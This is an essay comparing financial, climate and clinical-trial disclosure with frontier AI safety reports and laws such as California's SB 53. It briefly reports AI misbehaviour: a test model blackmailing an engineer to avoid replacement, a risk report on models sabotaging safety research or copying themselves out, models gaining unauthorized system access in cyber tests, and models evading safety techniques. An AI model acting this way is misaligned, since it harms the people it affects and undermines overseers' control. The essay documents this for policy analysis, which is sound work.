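# Where financial, climate and clinical disclosure stop being good models for frontier AI safety reports

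## Three disclosure regimes and the frontier AI safety report

A frontier AI safety report is an AI company's account of the dangers of its frontier models and the safeguards around them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them are called frontier developers. The dangers are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act against the wishes of the people running it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers began publishing safety reports voluntarily. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish at least a summary of their findings.

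Frontier AI safety reports have an obvious weakness, because the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides what to write up, and has a product to sell. The California Legislature, in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), found that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Other industries had similar problems long before, and governments responded by forcing companies to disclose. Listed companies publish audited accounts, large emitters count their greenhouse gases, and the sponsors of drug trials post methods and results in a public registry. People who want better AI safety reports therefore tend to borrow from these fields and ask for an audit, a registry or a common unit of measurement. Whether such a practice would work for AI depends on why it worked in its original field, which reformers seldom explain.

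### Accounts, emissions and drug trials

In the United States, a company whose shares trade on a public exchange must file an annual report, Form 10-K, and three quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Anyone can read the filings online. The core of a 10-K is a set of financial statements: a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on a given day), an income statement (what it earned and spent over the year) and a cash flow statement (the cash that came in and went out). Managers also describe the business, list its risks and explain the year's results. They must include whatever is "material", roughly what a sensible investor would want to know. An outside accounting firm, which the company pays, audits the annual statements and signs an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under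 a common set of accounting rules. A board that Congress created in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the accounting firms.

Financial disclosure rules address the problem that managers know far more about a company than the people they ask for money. In the 1920s many American companies sold shares to the public while revealing little about their earnings. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Investors could still buy into a bad company, but the company first had to describe itself honestly.

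Climate disclosure is younger and much less settled. Companies usually report emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts greenhouse gases on one scale according to how much each warms the planet. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that two non-governmental bodies first issued in 2001, sorts a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from the company's own chimneys and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain from its suppliers to its customers. Many companies also describe how climate change threatens their business, for instance by flooding a factory.

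Which companies must report depends heavily on where they operate. A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and take in more than $1 billion a year to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, and to have an outside firm check the figures. At least at first, this check is lighter than a financial audit, because the reviewer states only that it found nothing to suggest a serious error. The European Union's 2022 directive requires sustainability statements in companies' annual reports, but the EU has since narrowed it to the largest firms. The SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks when states and companies sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. Much other climate disclosure is voluntary, including companies' answers to questionnaires from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data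 for investors.

Climate disclosure is unstable partly because its supporters disagree about its purpose. Financial regulators wanted investors to see losses that share prices might not reflect. Campaigners and some legislatures wanted to create public pressure on companies to emit less. An investor worried about flood damage to a company's sites does not need to know the scope 3 emissions from its customers, but those emissions may be a campaigner's main concern.

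For clinical trials, a 2007 US law requires whoever is responsible for testing a drug or medical device, usually the manufacturer or a university, to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Library of Medicine, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Phase 1 trials, the earliest, are exempt. The entry describes the participants, the treatment they will get and the outcome the researchers will treat as the main result. Summary results, including harms to participants, are generally due within a year of the last measurement of that outcome. Journal referees review the work if the researchers publish it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes much further when a manufacturer applies to sell a new drug, because its statisticians get data on individual patients and can redo the analysis before the drug reaches the market.

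ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, mainly to help patients find trials they could join. The wider duties of 2007 were meant to stop sponsors from hiding trials that went badly. In 2004 the New York attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials in children and adolescents and published only one, while the others suggested little benefit and a possible rise in suicidal thinking. A doctor who read every published paper could still have been misled about the drug. Auditing the published paper would not have helped, because the missing evidence was in the unpublished trials.

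### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a safety report on one model, or sometimes two, that the developer publishes at or near release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came out on the same day as the models in May 2025 and ran to about 120 pages. Anthropic's own staff wrote it. They described in general terms how they had trained the models, then reported how often the models refused harmful requests, how well they resisted instructions hidden in web pages, and how they behaved when a test gave them a motive to misbehave. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from a company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs of one version of the test.

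The last part of the card covered the most severe dangers: help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to do AI research without supervision. Anthropic compared the results with thresholds it had set for itself in a published policy. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, and it released the model with them switched on. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against releasing it, and Anthropic printed that advice in the card. But no outside body signed off on the whole document, and no regulator had to approve it before the models went on sale.

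Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that a company uses only internally may never get one. Risk reports are meant to fill that gap by periodically assessing the danger from all of a developer's models, including those that only its own staff use. An early attempt was Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025 as practice for the reports that its policy would require for more capable models. It was much shorter than the system card and read more like a legal argument than a test log. The report examined how the models that the company was running in the summer of 2025 might do lasting damage on their own initiative, for example by quietly spoiling safety research or copying themselves out of the company's computers. It weighed the evidence on each route and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not quite zero.

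Two reviews accompanied the pilot risk report, one from a separate team inside Anthropic and one from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. The pilot was narrower than a full risk report would be because it left out deliberate misuse, but it still shows how a risk report differs from a system card. A system card consists mostly of results from particular tests, whereas the main product of a risk report is a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is, supported only in part by test results.

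### The duties in law

Developers invented both formats, and legislators then wrote laws around them. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to bring about safety. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and adopts key parts of the experts' report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

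SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report at or before release. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make certain weapons, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A system card that contains the required information counts as compliance. For models used internally, large developers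 send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the public has no right to see these summaries. Developers may redact published documents on certain grounds, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending text before the New York State Senate (2026) copies most of California's reporting duties nearly word for word. Its most telling addition is a new office to receive the reports on internal use, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them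 and renew it at least every two years.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law follows the California and New York model, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Starting in 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), found no counterpart to this requirement in the California or New York laws.

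The European arrangement differs in that the full document goes to a regulator. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how the makers of the riskiest ones can meet some of those duties. Signing is voluntary, and the independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting describe the chapter as one way of complying. Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report with its analysis of the risks and its reasons for accepting them. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to reduce risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, and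 makers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

In late November 2026 the United States still had no federal equivalent. Bills in Congress would require audits and evaluations before release, but none had become law, as Tam wrote in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California may go further. On November 18 the state recommended legislation on safety and security standards and continuing oversight, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. For now, the developers themselves write the safety reports that SB 53 requires.

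### The case for borrowing

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early and careful case for organized reporting. Its ten authors included researchers at the University of Toronto, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Google DeepMind. They argued that developers hold most of the information about what their models can do, and that governments cannot design sensible rules without it. They expected reporting to make risks better known, push careless developers to adopt the habits of careful ones, and let officials act on dangers that only a government can handle, such as a new capability with military uses. They pointed to healthcare, finance and aviation as industries where reporting already serves these purposes, and hoped that safety would become as uncontroversial a part of AI development as they took it to be in healthcare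 and finance.

Under the scheme, developers would tell only the government how they build their models, including details of training runs still under way. They would share test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own. Some reports could be anonymous. Kolt and colleagues also wanted legal protection for companies that report in good faith, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, and penalties for those that misreport, with approved auditors to help catch them. So the plan takes its enforcement tools from public disclosure regimes but, unlike a company's annual report, keeps much of the information from the public.

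Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. This problem hardly arises with a company's debts, which exist whether or not anyone looks for them, but a model's dangerous ability can stay unknown until someone pays for the test that reveals it. Kolt and colleagues listed this disincentive to test among the problems of legal liability and proposed the protection for good-faith reporting as a remedy. The protection would make honest reporting less risky, but a company could still choose not to test for abilities it would rather not know about.

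The experts whose report shaped SB 53 also looked to other industries, drawing on the record of tobacco and oil companies, whose own scientists understood the harm of their products well before the public did. A more recent complaint is that self-written reports are not enough. Moses (2026), a newcomer to the field, claims in the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers' risk reports consistently understate the threats, and he makes more independent outside evaluation a high priority. He offers no count to support the claim, but the case for outside evaluation does not depend on it, because outsiders have reason to want a check on a self-interested report even when it is accurate.

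### Device, job, condition

Comparisons between AI and these older fields easily become lists of similarities and differences. A frontier model resembles a drug in that its developer tests it before release, and differs in that people do not ingest it, but neither fact settles whether a trial registry would be useful for AI. It is more productive to take one practice at a time and ask four questions about it.

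To judge whether a reporting practice from another field, such as an audit, a registry or a common unit, would work for frontier AI, we first identify the job it does in its original field. We describe that job concretely, as in "stops a sponsor from hiding a failed trial", because "transparency" is too vague. We then identify the condition in that field that the practice needs in order to do the job. A registry catches hidden trials only if outsiders can tell that a trial took place and compare the list of trials with the list of published results. Finally, we ask whether the condition holds for frontier AI.

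A "no" at the last step can mean that a condition depends on arithmetic or biology and no committee can create it, or that people could build it but haven't yet. Carbon accounting needed conditions that people had to build. Scientists had to work out conversion factors before anyone could add methane to carbon dioxide, and companies and campaigners then had to agree on whose emissions to count. If a condition is missing because nobody has built it yet, the device may be worth borrowing later. It may also be useful for a smaller purpose now, as long as its supporters stop claiming it serves the larger one.

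Nutrition labels are a simple first case. They list calories, sugar, salt and so on per serving so that shoppers can compare packaged foods, such as two cereals, before choosing one. Several conditions make this possible. Shoppers have a reason to read the label because they or their families will eat the food. Any competent laboratory can measure the sugar in a box off the shelf, and the FDA treats a product as mislabelled if the measured sugar exceeds the stated amount by more than 20%. A box bought next month will contain much the same cereal. Finally, knowing the sugar content doesn't help anyone cause harm.

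A similar panel for a frontier model might include the line "Help with biological weapons: low", but every condition that lets the label work for sugar would fail or at least weaken here. A software company choosing a model to write code has little reason to read the line, because an attack would harm strangers as much as the company. Two laboratories could test the same model and get different results, depending on how hard each tries to draw out the ability. The developer may update the model next month and keep the name. Listing the steps where the model helps most would give readers enough detail to check the line, but it would also help someone planning an attack.

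The label still works for some disclosures. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish seven basic facts about a new model, including its release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. These facts suit a label because they affect the customer who reads them, and if a developer lists Korean as a supported language but the model cannot handle it, a customer who uses the model in Korean will soon find out.

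## Who reads the report and who bears the harm

A customer who buys a model for its Korean and gets poor Korean bears the loss and can take their business elsewhere. Investors are in much the same position with company accounts. They lose money if the company is in worse shape than it claimed, so they have a reason to read the accounts, or to pay someone to read them, and a way to respond. Reformers who want AI safety reports to work like company accounts are hoping that developers will behave better once readers can see the risks. The argument against them runs roughly as follows:

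1. Financial disclosure disciplines companies because the people reading the accounts are the people at risk.
2. Investors can act on bad news by selling, by paying less for the shares, or by suing if the company misled them.
3. The worst harms from frontier AI would fall mostly on third parties, meaning people who never bought the model, used it or invested in its maker.
4. Third parties have no shares to sell, no price to lower, and little to sue over until the harm has happened.

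Conclusion: disclosure alone will not make developers reduce the worst risks.

The conclusion is probably right, but some of the claims supporting it are weaker than others, and the exceptions help show who should read safety reports.

### Materiality and the capped loss

Under US securities law, the test of which facts a company must not leave out is based on what matters to investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder claimed that a company had omitted important facts when it asked shareholders to approve a sale of its assets. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied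 it was discussing a merger, the Court extended the test to people buying and selling shares. Because a merger may never happen, the Court told judges to consider both how probable it was and how much it would matter to the company.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that people who worry about AI risk weigh probability against magnitude, as securities lawyers do. But in judging magnitude, someone studying AI risk counts the harm to everybody, whereas a securities lawyer counts the effect on one company.

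Shareholders can bear only a small part of the expected harm from a frontier developer. Suppose a developer is worth $850 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected cost to society is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion a year. Shareholders have limited liability, so the most they can lose is the value of their shares. Their expected loss is $850 billion ÷ 10,000, or $85 million a year, which is 0.01% of the company's value. The remaining $915 million a year falls on other people.

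Suppose the developer could remove the risk entirely for $200 million a year. The benefit to society would be five times the cost, but shareholders would be spending $200 million to avoid an $85 million loss, so a company run purely for them would not do it. Publishing the numbers doesn't change this, because investors could understand the risk perfectly and still prefer that the company keep the money.

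More generally, if the yearly probability is p, the harm is H and the company's value is V, the expected cost to society is p × H, while shareholders expect to lose at most p × min(H, V), which stops growing once H exceeds V. A developer with the same probability of causing $100 trillion of harm would cost its shareholders the same $85 million, so nobody could tell from the share prices which company was more dangerous.

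A risk that recurs every year lowers the share price by more than a single year's risk would. If investors value the company at 25 times its annual profit, a permanent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ruin lowers its value by about 0.25%, which is still well within an ordinary day's movement in the share price.

Developers may still disclose catastrophic risks. Lawyers like to put remote dangers in the risk section of a filing because investors find it harder to sue a company that warned them. The cap affects how hard investors push a company to act on a danger more than it affects whether the company mentions it.

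The example also ignores smaller disasters, which can hurt shareholders more than they hurt everyone else. If an AI system did $50 billion of damage and governments responded by banning the developer's models, shareholders could lose the full $850 billion. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned that a significant incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. So shareholders have good reason to worry about medium-sized disasters, including ones that a rival causes. Their incentive to prevent disasters is weakest, relative to the stakes, for the very largest. The blogger thezvi gives the extreme case in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he points out that the company's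 shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Readers who might act for other people

Many shareholders own stock in companies across the market. A pension fund with shares in a frontier developer probably also has shares in the banks, airlines and power companies that a large cyberattack would hit. Suppose $3 trillion of the $10 trillion in harm fell on other listed companies. Investors who owned the same fraction of every listed company would then face a combined expected loss of $385 million a year instead of $85 million, and they would want the developer to buy the $200 million safeguard. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in 2020 that similar reasoning explains why big asset managers have pressed oil companies to cut emissions, even at some cost to those companies' profits.

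This objection is serious, but it depends on investors being able to influence the company, and at Anthropic they mostly can't. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Index funds can't easily sell their shares either, because they are meant to hold whatever is in the index. Shareholders of most US companies can put proposals to a vote, but the votes don't bind managers, and the SEC is moving to make it harder for shareholders to press companies, according to *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026). It also isn't obvious which way diversified investors would push, because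 they own companies that expect to profit from better AI, and some of these investors would rather have it sooner.

Insurers have their own money at stake and could demand to see test results before quoting a price. But an insurer limits what it will pay out, much as limited liability caps a shareholder's losses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurance could make developers more careful about data breaches and faulty agents, but would probably do less to prevent a pandemic.

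Business customers read system cards and can switch developers. They care whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files, but have much less reason to care what other customers do with it. Sometimes a customer wants fewer restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The government is also supposed to protect third parties, so one reader can have two conflicting interests.

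Even so, governments are the best placed of these readers. They answer to the people who would be harmed, at least in democracies, and they can fine a developer or stop a release. Clinical trials already depend on readers like this. Patients seldom read trial results, and most could not interpret them, but an ethics board reviews the trial before it starts, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug, and doctors can decline to prescribe it. The people at risk don't have to read the report if someone with the power and the duty to act for them does. A frontier safety report posted on a website has many readers, but few of them have both that power and that duty.

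Third parties can also sue, but lawsuits are a weak check before a disaster. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one, and people merely exposed to a small risk may struggle to qualify. After a disaster the injury would be obvious, but the company might not have enough money to compensate its victims. In the example above, even if the company could turn its entire $850 billion value into cash, victims would recover only 8.5 cents for each dollar of harm. SB 53 would not help them either, because only California's attorney general can sue for its penalties.

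### What the Toxics Release Inventory did

Pollution reporting is one test of whether disclosure can protect third parties. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. It requires industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals to report each year how many pounds of each they release into the air, water and land. The law set no limit on the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989, and people could look up the releases from nearby factories.

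In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, after allowing for the movement of the market as a whole. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) then found that the companies with the largest price drops went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases across the country fell by nearly half over roughly the inventory's first decade.

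This may not show that investors respond to harm to outsiders, because they may have been reacting only to the money the company could lose through cleanup bills, lawsuits or stricter rules. If so, the inventory worked because other laws already made pollution expensive, and the new figures helped investors estimate the cost.

The fall in reported releases has other explanations. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and manufacturers were phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals during the same years. Madhu Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that chemical companies whose shares fell after the annual publication of the data cut pollution at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, with a negligible effect on the total. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might reflect plants dropping below the reporting threshold.

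Some of the reports may have been wrong. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' numbers also suggested inaccurate reporting. The neighbours seem to have reacted less than the investors. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that the inventory had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, which one would expect to fall if people responded to a polluter by moving away.

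The Toxics Release Inventory probably did reduce some pollution, but by an uncertain amount and with a lot of help. Frontier AI safety reports have less of that help. A factory releases chemicals every year, and the people who live nearby know they are at risk and have a local newspaper and a member of Congress. A language model has no equivalent group of neighbors. The harm these reports cover may never happen, or may happen once, so investors have no annual figure to track.

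### What became of climate disclosure

Climate disclosure is closer to the AI case because emissions harm people all over the world, most of whom have no connection with the company responsible. Reformers have tried to make companies report either by arguing that investors need the information or by passing laws on behalf of everyone else.

The SEC's 2024 climate disclosure rule was written for investors, and its final version was cautious. It dropped the scope 3 emissions included in the original proposal, and it required only larger companies to report scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only where these were material to investors. The commission approved it by three Democratic votes to two Republican ones, as the Associated Press reported in *SEC moves to repeal rule* (2026). The rule was suspended weeks later, so companies never had to comply with it.

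On May 29, 2026, the SEC, which by then had no Democratic members, proposed to rescind its entire climate disclosure rule. It said the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority, cost too much and strayed "well beyond the policy concerns of the federal securities laws" (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda classed emissions among "non-financial issues" that Congress could tell the SEC to regulate if it wished (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*). The rescission would also remove the requirement for an outside check on emissions figures (Haddad, Nikonov and Strumolo, *Why SEC Climate Rule Rescission Wouldn't End Disclosure*, 2026).

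Environmental groups replied that climate risk is financial risk. They had little choice, because supporters of the rule could do little to persuade the SEC by talking about people whose homes might flood. Anyone who wants to use the SEC to protect the public from AI will have the same problem.

The European Union wrote its disclosure rules for outsiders as well as investors. Its 2022 directive uses two tests, which Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) explains. Information has financial materiality if it matters to investors and lenders, and impact materiality if it matters to people concerned with the company's effects on society and the environment. A company must report a topic that passes either test. The directive would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In early 2026, after complaints about cost, the EU kept both tests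 but limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which excluded the great majority.

In 2023 California passed two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires emissions reports and is aimed at the general public, while SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to describe how climate change threatens their finances. Business groups sued to block both. In November 2025 a federal appeals court barred the state from enforcing SB 261 while it considered the case, but it did not block SB 253. State regulators then set August 10, 2026 as the first deadline for emissions reports.

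Disclosure rules for outsiders can last without investors behind them. The Toxics Release Inventory had none at the start and is still running after almost forty years. In 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file a short form without release figures, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. The SEC rule fell even though many large investors supported it. For both the inventory and California's emissions law, a legislature explicitly ordered disclosure for the public's benefit. The SEC had only a general power to protect investors, and a new majority could decide that climate was outside it.

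SB 53 has the sturdier foundation because the California Legislature passed it to protect the public. But its supporters should worry that business groups are challenging the climate laws on free speech grounds, arguing that the state is compelling companies to speak. A summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the judgments about future danger in SB 261 than like an emissions total, which is closer to plain fact.

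### AI risk in securities filings

Some reformers want to use the SEC anyway. Strauss and colleagues want it to say which AI risks are material, to add a section on AI to the annual 10-K, and to prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI. They also want companies to report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which listed companies file within days of important events. Their model is a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding it is material. They believe the rule has made disclosure faster and easier to compare.

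They have a good case that current filings are thin. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and found almost nothing but commercial news such as licensing deals and computing contracts. Annual reports contain slightly more about risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched over 30,000 10-K filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the passages were generic.

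Better filings would help investors, but they would help third parties only incidentally. Strauss and colleagues' examples of a material incident are widespread model failures, long outages, errors the company must correct for customers, and loss of access to another company's model, all of which hurt the company that files. Strauss and colleagues say they prefer to measure real effects on business instead of "an abstract AI capability". This is sensible for investors, but a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is an abstract capability until somebody uses it.

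The cyberattack rule has the same limitation. It covers compromises of the filing company's own information systems. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim has suffered the kind of incident the rule covers, but the developer generally has not.

Anthropic has already had incidents like this and described them to investors in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, before joining the Nasdaq on November 19. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. In that section, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at someone's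 personal information. According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions.

Mills called the filing unusually candid, while Thezvi, who read it closely, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Both descriptions can be fair. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but in the passages Boston 25 News quoted, each danger leads to harm to the company. For instance, models might improve too quickly for safety measures to keep up, which "could adversely affect our business". The commentary site The State of AI had predicted in September that the filing would present catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, because securities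 law treats the worst outcome as financial.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to people other than investors. He points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public purpose, and that Delaware law already makes it report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. This is a promising start, but the law only requires the company to send this report to its shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Some of Chakravorti's examples of missing harms, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged people by mistake and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, were not Anthropic's doing. They are good examples of people harmed without their consent,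 but a company's risk statement would have to cover its own products.

So far, the listing seems to have changed the audience and the legal stakes more than the findings. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus without proving intent to deceive, while a system card on a website carries no such automatic liability. But Anthropic had already described many of the prospectus's dangers in its system cards. There is also little sign that the warnings put buyers off, since the shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50. Developers' parent companies that listed long ago don't offer better evidence that a listing brings out new findings. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, reviewed the formal reports of 50 large companies in 2025, half of them in technology. Some companies mentioned that they published model or system cards, but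 none of the formal reports included the cards' findings.

Going public could make safety reports less frank. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. A lawyer who takes this seriously will want to read the next system card before it goes out, and may ask for changes. But Anthropic could now also be sued by a much larger group of shareholders if it overstates how safe a model is. Nobody can yet say which pressure will have more effect, because the company will not file its first annual report until 2027.

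## Why accounts can be checked against themselves and risk estimates cannot

When Anthropic files its first annual report, what the company owns will equal what it owes plus what belongs to its shareholders, because bookkeepers record every transaction twice and the two sets of entries have to agree. Auditors routinely use similar overlaps, comparing a total from one record with another record that should give the same total, which accountants call reconciliation. The central claim of a safety report, that the risk of a catastrophe is low, has no second record to compare it with.

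### An invented sale

Double-entry bookkeeping rests on one equation:

assets = liabilities + equity

A company's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity. Assets are what the company owns, including money that customers owe it. Liabilities are its debts. Equity, the owners' share, is the money they put in plus the profits the company has kept. Accountants call this equation an accounting identity because it holds by definition among amounts that the company records separately.

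For example, a small company might have $100,000 in the bank, of which it borrowed $40,000 and its owners put in $60,000. To impress a lender, a manager invents a $50,000 sale. Ignoring tax and the cost of the goods, if he adds it only to sales, profit and equity each rise by $50,000, and the books show $100,000 of assets against $150,000 of debts and equity. Any bookkeeper would spot the mismatch the same day, so the manager needs a matching entry. Since no money has arrived, he records that a customer owes the company $50,000, which accountants call a receivable.

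| In thousands of dollars | Cash | Owed by customers | Total assets | Debts | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invented sale | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After it | 100 | 50 | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Later, if he claims the customer paid | 150 | 0 | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Later, if he gives up on the debt | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Every row balances, but the manager now has a false receivable that no customer will ever pay. If he writes the debt off, the invented profit disappears with it. If he records it as paid, the cash column is $50,000 higher than the bank statement. He could also leave the debt on the books and invent another sale next year. Suppose genuine customers buy $200,000 of goods a year and pay promptly, and he adds $50,000 of invented sales every year. After five years customers appear to owe $250,000, as much as the company claims to sell in a year. Because real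 customers usually pay within a month or two, a lender could see from the published accounts alone that something was wrong.

Double-entry books allow a bookkeeper to calculate equity in two ways. One is to subtract debts from assets. The other is to add the owners' contributions to sales, then subtract costs and payments to the owners. An error in only one calculation makes the two figures differ. A balance sheet drawn up from scratch on a single day does not allow this check, because equity is then simply whatever remains after subtracting debts from assets.

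If the manager forges a bank statement to match the third row of the table, the books are consistent, and someone has to check with the bank to detect the fraud. The bookkeeping still helps, because he had to support the false sale with a false bank balance, and the bank has its own record of that balance.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed companies, in 2018. It reported that much of its profit came from partner firms, mainly in Asia and the Middle East, which processed card payments where Wirecard had no licence. The partners supposedly paid its commissions into accounts that a trustee held for it. Its books recorded the commissions first as receivables and then as cash, as they should. By the end of 2019 the trustee accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total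 assets.

The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, while reporters at the *Financial Times* were questioning whether the company's Asian business was real. In April 2020, KPMG reported after a special investigation that it could not verify the revenue Wirecard claimed from its partners. That June, two banks in the Philippines that supposedly held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing the accounts were fake. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

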